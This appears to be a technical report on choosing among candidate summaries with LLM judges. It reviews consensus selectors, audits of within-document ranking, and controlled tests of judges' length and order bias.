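Smoothie-Global's scores on TriviaQA and MATH match Qwen2's exactly, so it evidently chose that model for both. Llama was 12 points better on TriviaQA, and Qwen2.5 was more than 9 points better on MATH. A likely reason is that the two Qwen models answer alike. Smoothie takes any three models and uses the squared distances between their answers:

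A's estimated error = (distance AB + distance AC − distance BC) / 2

If the distance between A and B is 2 and the other two distances are 5, A and B each get an estimated error of 1 and C gets 4. This estimate is reasonable if the models err independently, as the formula assumes. But if A and B were related models that made the same mistake, the distances could be the same, and the formula would give C the largest error even though C was right.

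A selector that relies on surface similarity can also choose a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues describe a TriviaQA question about a rowing club that two models answered correctly and two incorrectly. Agent-Forest picked a wrong answer because its wording overlapped most with the others. The panel scored each correct answer 2.39 and each wrong one 1.18.

Of these tests, only Guha and colleagues' own include summaries. With five models of about 7 billion parameters, Smoothie-Global raised ROUGE-2 from 13.7 for a random model to 14.5 on CNN/DailyMail, and from 6.9 to 8.4 on XSum. Choosing the model that did best on 50 labelled examples gave 14.5 and 8.3, so the labels added nothing here. With smaller models, Smoothie-Global gained 1.4 points on CNN/DailyMail and nothing on XSum. When it chose among prompts for Llama-2 instead of models, its choice for CNN/DailyMail scored 6.9, below the 7.3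 of a random prompt.

### When weighting the judges pays

Weighting the judges in LLM-PeerReview raised the average score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. Weights help more when judges differ widely in accuracy. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 judges and reward models to choose among repeated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. On some tasks, the accuracy of the best and worst of the 33 differed by up to 37.5 points. Weights learned from the correct answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points.

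Their system, Weaver, avoids most of that labelling. It discards the least useful judges and estimates the reliability of the rest from their pattern of agreement, much as LLM-PeerReview does. Its choices averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, a more expensive OpenAI reasoning model. Weaver still uses correct answers for 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right. For a summarization pipeline, the equivalent might be a few documents whose candidate summaries a person has marked as acceptable or not.

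### Direct scores and judged agreement

An LLM judge can also measure similarity in consensus selection. The judge scores one candidate against another, which the prompt presents as the reference answer. A candidate's judged agreement is its average score against all the others. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared selection by judged agreement with direct scoring, using the same judge and the same settings for generating candidates.

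Five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, now several generations old, wrote 30 candidates for each AlpacaEval instruction. The main judge was Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained to grade text from 1 to 5 with or without a reference. GPT-4o then compared each chosen response with one from GPT-4, and a correction removed the advantage of longer responses. The baseline was greedy decoding, which generates a single response by always adding the most probable next token.

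| Selector | Average gain over greedy decoding, in points |
|---|---|
| Longest candidate | −3.51 |
| Agreement by embedding similarity | −1.42 |
| Agreement by ROUGE-1 | 1.33 |
| Agreement by BERTScore | 1.50 |
| Direct score from the judge | 1.74 |
| Judged agreement | 3.62 |

Direct scoring did barely better than counting shared words, which requires no judge. Judged agreement gained twice as much. Its choices were slightly longer than those of most other methods, but far shorter than those picked by embedding similarity or by length. Those two selectors did worse than greedy decoding, so length alone can't explain the gain.

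The pattern held for other judges. The next table shows gains on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Direct score | Judged agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

In every pair of related judges, the larger one gained more from agreement, but not always from direct scoring. Llama-3 70B had the largest gain of all with pseudo-references, even though its prompt wrongly described each pseudo-reference as the best possible answer from a human expert.

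Wu and colleagues suggest that judges are more accurate when they have something to compare with, and that averaging many verdicts reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Their experiment doesn't show which matters more. With 30 candidates, judged agreement takes 870 comparisons per instruction, while direct scoring takes only 30 scores. A fairer control would have scored each candidate directly 29 times and averaged the results.

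Ties are another possible cause. If a judge gives 30 candidates whole-number scores from 1 to 5, at least six must share a score. Starling-RM-7B, a reward model with continuous scores, gained 0.34 on MT-Bench by direct scoring, more than Prometheus 2 7B gained from agreement. The possible explanations Wu and colleagues mention include Starling's finer scores and training that suits the benchmark. A developer with a good reward model may therefore not need hundreds of comparisons.

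A version of agreement that takes less compute puts all 30 candidates into one prompt and asks a model to pick the most consistent one. With Llama 3.1 models, this gained 2.35 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.85 for judged agreement.

### How many candidates are enough

For Llama-2 70B, the gains from both direct scoring and judged agreement levelled off at about 20 candidates. Under the normal model, going from 20 to 30 candidates should increase the gain by only about 9%, or about 0.3 points for this generator, which is too little to notice in a win rate. It also raises the number of comparisons for judged agreement from 380 to 870. Neither method showed the decline that over-optimization would cause, but 30 candidates may be too few to reveal it.

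The variety of the candidates also mattered. Wu and colleagues generated most of theirs at a temperature of 0.3, which allows little randomness. The result improved as the temperature rose to about 1.0, but above that the candidates themselves became much worse.

Even the better selector probably missed most of the possible gain. For answers by Llama-3 8B, Wu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between judged agreement and GPT-4o's scores among candidates for the same question. It averaged between 0.05 and 0.14, depending on the judge. In the normal model, that would mean recovering roughly 5 to 14% of the possible gain, although inconsistency in GPT-4o's own scores lowers this estimate.

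The results of a small human study were in the same direction as the automatic grades. Four volunteers compared 60 pairs of responses by Llama-2 70B. They preferred the response chosen by judged agreement in 18 pairs, the greedy response in 10, and neither in 32. If they had no real preference, a split at least this favourable to judged agreement would still occur about 9% of the time. For direct scoring, the split was 13 to 11 in favour of its choice over the greedy response.

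### Newer models and the room for improvement

A test with recent models shows that a selector may have little room to improve on the best generator when that generator is clearly ahead. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions without searching for sources. DeepSeek Flash graded the answers against detailed checklists. Claude averaged 70.5 points, GPT 64.8 and Gemini 62.6.

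A perfect selector, choosing the best answer to each question with hindsight, would have scored 72.35, less than 2 points above Claude alone. Grading errors inflate that score. A random choice would have averaged 66.0, so always using Claude has a recovery of 71%. A label-free judge would need to be very accurate to improve on that, as in the earlier theoretical example of a strong generator paired with a weaker one.

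The system under test merges the three answers instead of selecting one. It scored 70.98, and its small lead over Claude could be due to chance. Merging kept some details that selection would lose. The merged answers met 51% of the checklist items that exactly one of the three answers had met.

### What carries over to summaries

A judge of summaries can check them against the source document, whereas a judge on TriviaQA has to know the answer already. But judging summaries is a less definite task. Chen and colleagues' prompts follow each dataset's grading rule closely. For TriviaQA, the judge must ignore everything in a response except whether the right fact appears somewhere in it. No such rule can determine which of two accurate summaries has left out the less important point, so the panel's gains on factual questions and mathematics may overstate what it would achieve on summaries.

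Wu, Fernandes and colleagues' results on open-ended instructions are probably a better guide to summarisation. Judged agreement helped most with writing tasks and less with mathematics and code. The researchers suspect this is because few candidates are right when a task has a strict standard of correctness. This is encouraging for summaries, which rarely fail outright. But even judged agreement would penalise a useful detail that only one summary includes.

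The amount of text the judge has to read is a larger obstacle for summaries than for short questions. If every comparison includes a 6,000-word document, the judge has to read about 5.2 million words to measure judged agreement among 30 summaries, compared with 180,000 for direct scoring. Leaving the document out would avoid most of that reading, but the judge could then no longer detect an error that the summaries share.

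The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), several judges rated the same 1,920 programs, which unit tests had marked as right or wrong. Changing one word to make the instruction lenient instead of strict caused the Llama and Mistral judges to switch from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. A uniform shift like this would not change a ranking but could make a pass/fail check unreliable. Having judges write their own solutions first reduced overrating for those that could solve the problem but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B, which could not. A summary judge could similarly list a document's main points before seeing the candidate summaries, but this might help only if the judge is good at finding them.

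A bias shared by the selector and the grader is the hardest problem to rule out. If both score a confident tone higher, selection raises the grade without improving the text. A shared bias could explain part of the panel's gains on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, where a language model did the grading, but not its gains on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MATH, where the answers are checkable. In a test by Landesberg, GPT-5-mini recovered 52% of the available gain and GPT-4.1-nano only 2%, but the grader was GPT-5.2, which may have more biases in common with GPT-5-mini than a human reader would.

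## Audits: does the judge rank candidates for the same input correctly?

A selection audit checks whether the judge ranks several candidates for the same input correctly by comparing its scores with separate quality ratings. Developers more often pool summaries from many inputs and correlate the scores with the ratings. A judge can do well on that test and still choose badly among candidates for one input, because the pooled correlation also rises when the judge recognizes which documents are easy to summarize.

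### Agreement across documents and within one

Any judge score splits into two parts:

score = average score for the document + candidate's deviation from that average

All candidates for a document share its average score, so only their deviations from that average affect which one wins. Quality can also be split into a document average and each candidate's deviation from it. The table shows invented scores from 0 to 100 for six summaries of two documents.

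| Document | Candidate | Quality | Judge's score | Quality deviation | Judge's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town notice | A | 90 | 82 | +5 | −3 |
| Town notice | B | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Town notice | C | 80 | 88 | −5 | +3 |
| Technical report | D | 50 | 42 | +5 | −3 |
| Technical report | E | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical report | F | 40 | 48 | −5 | +3 |

Across all six summaries, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.95, because the summaries of the notice are much better than those of the other document and get much higher scores. Within each document, however, the judge ranks the summaries in exactly the reverse order of quality, so a selector using these scores would return the worst summary for both documents.

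Agreement about averages is still useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on single texts tend to cancel out over many inputs. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, scored the responses of five chatbot set-ups to the same prompts. Its raw average scores ranked pairs of set-ups correctly 91% of the time. Averaging doesn't help a selector, which makes a separate decision for every document.

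Tests of summary judges often pool documents too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained models to predict which of ten LLM judges would agree with people about a given text, then gave those judges more weight. To score summaries for completeness, they merged three datasets and tuned the panel to maximize its rank correlation with human scores across the merged set. A panel could raise that correlation just by recognizing which documents or datasets tend to get low ratings, so the result doesn't show how well the panel would choose among summaries of one document.

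### An audit of best-of-four selection

Landesberg measured both kinds of agreement on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. The judge, which Landesberg names as GPT-5, scored each response separately, and the highest-scoring response won.

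| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with reference scores over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Judge's choice is the best response | 31.6% (25% expected by chance) |
| Pairs of responses with tied scores | 67% |

A developer who took the overall correlation of 0.47 and applied the normal model would expect a recovery of 47%, more than twice the real figure. The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation lies between prompts, 74% of it for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores. The two kinds of agreement combine like this:

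overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

By our own calculation from the reported figures, the first term is 0.41 and the second is 0.06. So a judge with a perfect within-prompt correlation would score only 0.63 overall, while one that ranked responses at random would still score 0.41.

The gap between the overall and within-input correlations is smaller where inputs differ less. Landesberg also audited a judge on 512 competition mathematics problems, where differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variation in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38, and the within-problem correlation was 0.30.

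Ties also make it harder to pick the best response. In a sample of 500 chat prompts, at least two responses shared the top score 99% of the time. The judge's scores also changed little with quality. When one response had a reference score 10 points above its rivals' average, the judge typically scored it only 1.8 points higher than them. If the judge's roughly 20 distinct scores were evenly spaced, they would be about 5 points apart, so rounding would often erase a 1.8-point difference.

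Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help much. A developer can use some rated examples to convert a judge's scores into more realistic ones, such as turning an 80 into a 70, but the same candidate wins as long as the adjustment keeps the scores in order. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores this way, their overall correlation rose by 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

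### Whether pairwise comparison is the remedy

If the judge can tell two responses apart but gives them the same score, asking for a direct comparison should recover the lost information. On Landesberg's 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of those pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. The direct comparison named a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. This accuracy suggests that rounding had hidden the judge's ability to tell responses apart.

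Those recovery figures are for choosing between two responses. In 500 of the pairs, an ordinary response is compared with a deliberately bad one, which makes both methods look better. The results for choosing among four responses are less consistent.

| Judge and comparisons | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, some pairs missing | 3,741 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
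| GPT-4.1-mini, all six pairs | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5, all six pairs | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the first row, almost no prompt had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. In the other two rows, pairwise judging did worse and used at least twice as many tokens. Those samples are small enough that chance could explain the differences, but the results give no reason to run the extra comparisons.

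### Where the reference scores came from

In the third row, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain with separate scores, compared with 21.0% in the main audit. The reference scores may explain the difference.

Landesberg used scores that came with the data and does not name their source. The prompts and set-ups match those of Landesberg and Narayan, whose reference scores came from GPT-5. If the data are the same, no person rated the responses, and the main audit compares GPT-5's scores with scores from the same version of GPT-5.

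If the same model produced both sets of scores, their low agreement is odd. The reference scores tied for 16% of pairs and the judge's for 67%, a large difference for one model using the same scale. Landesberg and Narayan also report that GPT-5 was not available at a temperature of 0, the setting Landesberg gives for the judge. One explanation is that the judge's scores actually came from GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the earlier paper. Nano had similar correlations, 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, in the test against GPT-5.2 where it recovered only 2% of the gain.

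Neither paper confirms this explanation. If it is right, the jump from 21% to 61% on matched pairs came at least partly from using a better judge, so it is weaker evidence that the pairwise format helps.

The gap between overall and within-prompt agreement is not specific to that one judge. Landesberg repeated the audit with five other judges on about 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
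|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stays close to the within-prompt correlation, as the normal model predicts. GPT-5.2 has a large lead, but it is the judge most closely related to the model that probably produced the reference scores. The table is therefore safer as evidence that the two correlations differ than as evidence that GPT-5.2 would choose the summaries people prefer.

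An audit's results depend on the candidates as well as the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to the main audit, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four responses.

When a pipeline samples one model repeatedly, its candidates may instead be very alike. The only test of that case used 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, true recovery could easily be 30 percentage points higher.

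### Summary judges compared with human readers

For summaries, the closest thing to a within-document audit is a study by Liu and colleagues that compared human summaries with those of five recent models. Each of 1,820 inputs had six summaries, one by a person and one by each model. Three crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and ranked the six overall. The five models then judged the summaries in the same way. The summaries they saw were unlabelled and in random order.

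Liu and colleagues calculated agreement for each input separately, then averaged across inputs, so a judge could not raise its result by recognizing easy documents. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge sided with the majority of human raters. The table gives the range across the five judges.

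| Criterion | Kendall's tau | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.72 to 0.78 | 78.8 to 84.2% |
| Faithfulness | 0.66 to 0.74 | 73.4 to 82.5% |
| Coherence | 0.70 to 0.78 | 71.5 to 78.3% |
| Conciseness | 0.61 to 0.76 | 72.2 to 77.6% |

In the normal model, pairwise agreement of 71.5 to 84.2% corresponds to a within-document correlation of 0.63 to 0.88. That is much higher than the 0.27 in the chat audit, and here the ratings came from people. Newer judges and having all six summaries in one prompt may each explain some of the difference.

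The set of candidates probably accounts for some of it too. Five of the 15 pairs for each input include the human summary, which usually won by a clear margin. If a judge got 95% of those pairs right and 80% of all pairs, it would be right on only 72.5% of the ten pairs that match one model's summary with another's, the only kind a pipeline has. The 95% is invented, but removing the human summary would probably lower the real figures in the same way. The five models' summaries also differ more from one another than repeated samples from one model would.

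### What happens when a selector rewards polish

The LLM judges also preferred the human summaries overall, ranking them above a given model's in 70 to 95% of cases, compared with 66 to 90% for the human raters. Liu and colleagues excluded each judge's verdict on its own summaries from this comparison.

Like the human raters, the judges scored the human-written summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but that advantage shrank or disappeared on coherence and conciseness. The judges rated Claude's and Kimi's summaries above the human-written ones for coherence, and Claude's and Gemini's above them for conciseness. The human raters preferred GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

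The candidates in a pipeline don't include a human summary, but the same trade-off appears between models. The next table gives the judges' average scores for two models relative to the human summary.

| Criterion | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4's lead over Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | −0.24 | −0.38 | +0.14 |
| Faithfulness | −0.34 | −0.49 | +0.15 |
| Coherence | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
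| Conciseness | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.13 |

The last column is an original calculation and is approximate because the two models had slightly different sets of judges. A selector would tend to choose GPT-5.4 if it considered only informativeness and faithfulness, and Claude if it considered only coherence and conciseness. With equal weights on the four criteria, GPT-5.4 leads by a total of 0.02 points, so the selector would barely favor it on average.

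A prompt that asks for the "best" summary leaves those weights up to the judge. If readers mainly need the right facts, a developer can ask for separate scores and give informativeness and faithfulness more weight. The judges matched human raters best on informativeness, which supports this approach. Informativeness is also likely to matter more for long documents. On scientific papers, the human summaries' lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest.

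### Information that the score leaves out

A judge may also detect more about a summary's quality than its score shows. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested this with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The models scored the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, a dataset in which 16 older systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the study treated their median rating as correct.

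For each criterion, a judge assigned probabilities to the scores 1 to 5. Its reported score was the average of the five scores, weighted by those probabilities and rounded to a whole number. Haldar and colleagues also recorded the judge's internal state just before it gave the score, which is a list of more than 5,000 numbers, most with no clear meaning on their own.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that re-expresses such a list as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. They kept the features that were active unusually often on summaries with high expert ratings or on those with low ones, which left 42 to 87 features per criterion. They then fitted a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the expert rating from the features, on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

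The table compares the reported scores and the probes with the expert ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Criterion | Gemma score | Gemma probe | Qwen score | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

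The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, although the differences for relevance could be noise. The largest gains were for fluency, where the reported scores agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. Those scores may still be usable for selection, because alpha falls when a judge is too strict or too lenient, even if it ranks summaries perfectly. For example, if the experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2, the order is identical but alpha is −0.47.

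The judges may have marked every summary down, because the prompt told them to look for formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. When Haldar and colleagues refitted the judges' output to the expert ratings, agreement improved, but the probes still matched the ratings more closely, so a difference in strictness doesn't explain the whole gap.

They did not test whether the probes choose better summaries. The article being summarized explained almost none of the variation in expert ratings, so the probes can't have done well by recognizing easy articles. But the system that wrote the summary explained up to 31%, so the probes may have benefited from recognizing weak systems. That would help less when one modern model writes every candidate.

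The probes also need expert ratings for training, so they are not label-free. A developer could train one on SummEval and apply it to new documents, much as earlier rerankers learned from existing reference summaries. But nobody has shown that this works on newer summaries or other kinds of text. Probing also requires access to the judge's internal state, which providers of commercial models generally do not give.

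A simpler option is to use the weighted average of the five scores without rounding it. This needs no labels and would break most ties, but the benefit may be small. When Landesberg averaged five repeated scores for each chat response, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, while accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close achieved most of that gain with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

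In seven of the eight cases, more of the features marked bad summaries than good ones. On the consistency criterion, Gemma had 66 features that marked bad summaries and 21 that marked good ones. Judges may therefore be better at rejecting a flawed candidate than at choosing between two sound ones. Haldar and colleagues caution that the pattern could also come from SummEval's criteria, which mostly describe faults, or from the way they selected features.

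### What to measure, and how many labels it takes

An audit of a summary selector should use the pipeline's own generators and real documents, without adding human summaries or deliberately bad ones. Raters need to see the source, or they can't judge faithfulness or notice omissions. They should also score content separately from style, so the developer can see which the selector rewards.

The main results are recovery and how much better the selected summaries are than the best single generator's. Within-document correlation and the share of documents with a tie for first place help explain a poor result. Finer scores may be enough if ties are common but the correlation is good, whereas a poor correlation means the pipeline needs a different judge.

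The documents should be a random sample. In Landesberg's simulations, concentrating on documents where the judge's scores were close gave an estimate of recovery with 1.2 to 2 times the variance of one from a random sample of the same size.

With reference scores for about 500 of the chat prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so 100 documents with four candidates each would give a margin of roughly 13 points either way. Those 400 ratings could distinguish a selector that recovers half the possible gain from one that chooses at random, but they could not reliably rank two reasonable selectors. Human ratings may also be noisier than the model-written scores behind this estimate, which would widen the margin.

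Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 labels for each new system to test whether a judge's scores for that system's output are too high or too low on average. A judge can pass this test and still rank each document's candidates badly.

If the only question is whether selection is worth using, raters can compare the selected summary with the one the pipeline would otherwise have returned. If they prefer the selected summary 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference, by a standard power calculation. Documents where the two summaries are identical don't count toward the 200.

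## Controlled tests of bias: length, order and the judge's own writing

A controlled test can measure a judge's bias without the separate quality ratings that an audit needs. It changes something that has no bearing on quality, such as which summary comes first, and counts how many verdicts change. Zarei and colleagues tested summary judges this way on 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025, after the models' training data ended. Four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) summarized the articles. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b then judged every pair in both orders. No person rated the summaries, so the results show what sways a judge but not which of its verdicts are right.

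### Length and how to equalize it

When the judges compared first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. Winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers.

Some of that preference may be justified. The instructions set a target of a tenth of the article's length, but GLM-4.5-Air's median first draft reached only 23% of that target. For an 800-word article, that would be about 18 words instead of 80, and a judge would have good reason to prefer a fuller summary.

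Zarei and colleagues then equalized the lengths with a loop called Divide-Verify-Refine. Ordinary code counts the words in each draft. If the count is more than 10% off the target, the loop gives the model the count, the target and the difference, and tells it to rewrite, without advising which facts to add or drop. After five failed drafts, the loop starts a new conversation and asks for 80% of the target length, then 60% in later restarts, while the code still checks against the real target. If no draft passes after 100 attempts, the loop keeps the closest one. This happened for only 4 of the 800 summaries.

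The loop took an average of 3.4 drafts per summary, from 1.4 for GPT-OSS-120b to 5.1 for GLM-4.5-Air. It guarantees only length. A rewrite can lose a fact or introduce a mistake, so a pipeline should check faithfulness after the last rewrite.

With the lengths equalized, the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs, and the average length gap between winner and loser shrank to about one word. Some preference for length may remain, because two summaries with an 80-word target can still differ by up to 16 words.

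The drop from 74% to 57% doesn't show how much judges reward padding, since the loop also made very short summaries more informative. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) ran a cleaner test that added words without adding facts. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, compared pairs of equivalent summaries before and after redundant text was appended to one of each pair. With a plain prompt, 4 to 11% of the verdicts moved towards the padded summary. Judges do reward padding, but the effect in this test was much smaller than the 74% figure might suggest.

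### What happens when the order changes

Swapping the order of two summaries can't change which is better, so if a judge picks whichever comes first both times, or whichever comes last, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. The table shows how often this happened in Zarei and colleagues' test when the judge had to name a winner, both for prompts with the article before the summaries and for prompts with the article after them.

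| Judge | Article before: first summary both times | Article before: last summary both times | Article after: first summary both times | Article after: last summary both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Adding the two figures for a layout gives the share of pairs on which swapping the order changed the winner. This share ranges from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would change its winner on 50% of pairs.

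In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first when the article comes before the summaries and the last when it comes after. DeepSeek's preference reversed completely when the layout changed, so position bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

Some of the changes are random. When the researchers sent GPT-OSS-120b identical prompts several times, about 15% of its forced-choice verdicts differed between any two runs. Randomness could therefore account for most of this judge's 24% reversal rate with the article last, and the nearly even split between first and last summaries fits that explanation. DeepSeek changed only 4% of its verdicts between identical runs, so order must explain most of its reversals.

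The rule about the article's position doesn't always hold. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine mostly small models compare human and machine summaries of about 100 words, with the article first. The larger judges tended to choose the last summary, which was further from the article, while the smaller ones tended to choose the first. Newer models can also be strongly biased. In tests on SummEval reported in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs. It chose the last summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, split much more evenly between first and last. Developers therefore have to test the judge and prompt they will actually use, but this requires no labels.

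Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges rely on position when they can't see a difference in quality. If so, the errors would do little harm, because the candidates would be about equally good. However, the pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more alike than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868. Fang and colleagues found more order-dependent verdicts when the two summaries shared more wording. Fang's pairs ranged from loosely similar to nearly identical, while all of Zarei's were closely matched, which may explain why only one study found a clear pattern.

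A fixed order is the worst arrangement for a pipeline. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek chose the first summary in 75.6% of its verdicts, so a pipeline that always listed one generator first would favour that generator regardless of quality. Shuffling the order spreads the errors evenly between generators but doesn't prevent them.

Judging both orders and combining the results removes more of the bias. If the judge strongly prefers A when A comes first (3 points) and slightly prefers B when B comes first (1 point), A wins by 2 points. Combining the scores this way cancels any position bonus that is the same size in both orders. If the judge reports probabilities, averaging them makes the same correction. For example, if A has a 90% chance of winning in first place and 40% in second, its average is 65%.

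Judging both orders also showed that circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are rare. Among groups of three summaries in which every pair had a consistent winner, at most 1.7% were circular. But only 15 to 46% of all groups of three met that condition, so a pipeline that ignores inconsistent verdicts will often lack a complete ranking.

### When the judge answers "Equal"

Forcing a judge to choose between two summaries it can't tell apart makes position bias more likely, so Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "Equal". Alone, this option increased disagreement between orders in six of eight cases, mainly because judges often answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek answered "Equal" only once in 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its rate of disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, because the new wording of the prompt changed its verdicts.

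They also tried a step called reflection. The judge first analyses each summary separately for consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. It then uses these analyses to compare the summaries on each of these four criteria. Because the judge analyses each summary alone, order can't affect the analyses, and the judge can reuse them in every comparison.

Combining reflection with "Equal" reduced disagreement by 44 to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that used neither measure. In seven of eight cases, that baseline was less consistent than simply asking for the better summary. Compared with this simpler prompt, the combination's results ranged from a 66% reduction in disagreement for DeepSeek to a 29% increase for GPT-4o-mini, both with the article first. These percentages were calculated for this report from the reported rates, and they compare verdicts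 on separate criteria with verdicts on overall quality.

The improvement also depends on which criteria count. The table shows GPT-5-mini's verdicts with the article last.

| Method | Same winner in both orders | Winner changes with order | "Equal" in one order only | "Equal" in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, forced choice | 51.4% | 48.6% | – | – |
| Overall quality with "Equal" | 37.9% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
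| Reflection with "Equal", all criteria | 13.2% | 7.8% | 19.9% | 59.1% |
| Reflection with "Equal", informativeness only | 32.8% | 20.3% | 37.4% | 9.4% |

Disagreement falls to 27.7% when averaged over the four criteria, largely because the judge calls almost every pair equal on coherence and fluency. On informativeness, it is still 57.7%. Deciding which summary keeps the more important facts remains difficult even when both are the same length, and this decision often matters most to a reader.

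A researcher comparing models can record a tie, but a pipeline has to return one summary. Across all judges and layouts, reflection with "Equal" produced a consistent winner in only 9 to 29% of comparisons, so a pipeline using it would need a fallback rule for most decisions. If one generator has a better record, the pipeline can use its summary by default and switch only when the other has a clear lead. Otherwise, it can choose at random, ask a different judge or use the verdict on informativeness alone. With more than two candidates, it can count "Equal" as half a win for each summary in the pair.

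A more consistent judge can lead to worse choices. Suppose that for each document one of two summaries is better, and the pipeline picks at random whenever the judge gives no consistent winner. A forced-choice judge names a consistent winner for 60% of documents and is correct for 75% of those. The pipeline then returns the better summary 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 65% of the time. A judge that can answer "Equal" names a consistent winner for only 25% of documents and is correct for 80% of those, so the pipeline returns the better summary 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 57.5% of the time. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for this method. If the summaries the judge calls equal really are equally good, the extra ties do no harm.

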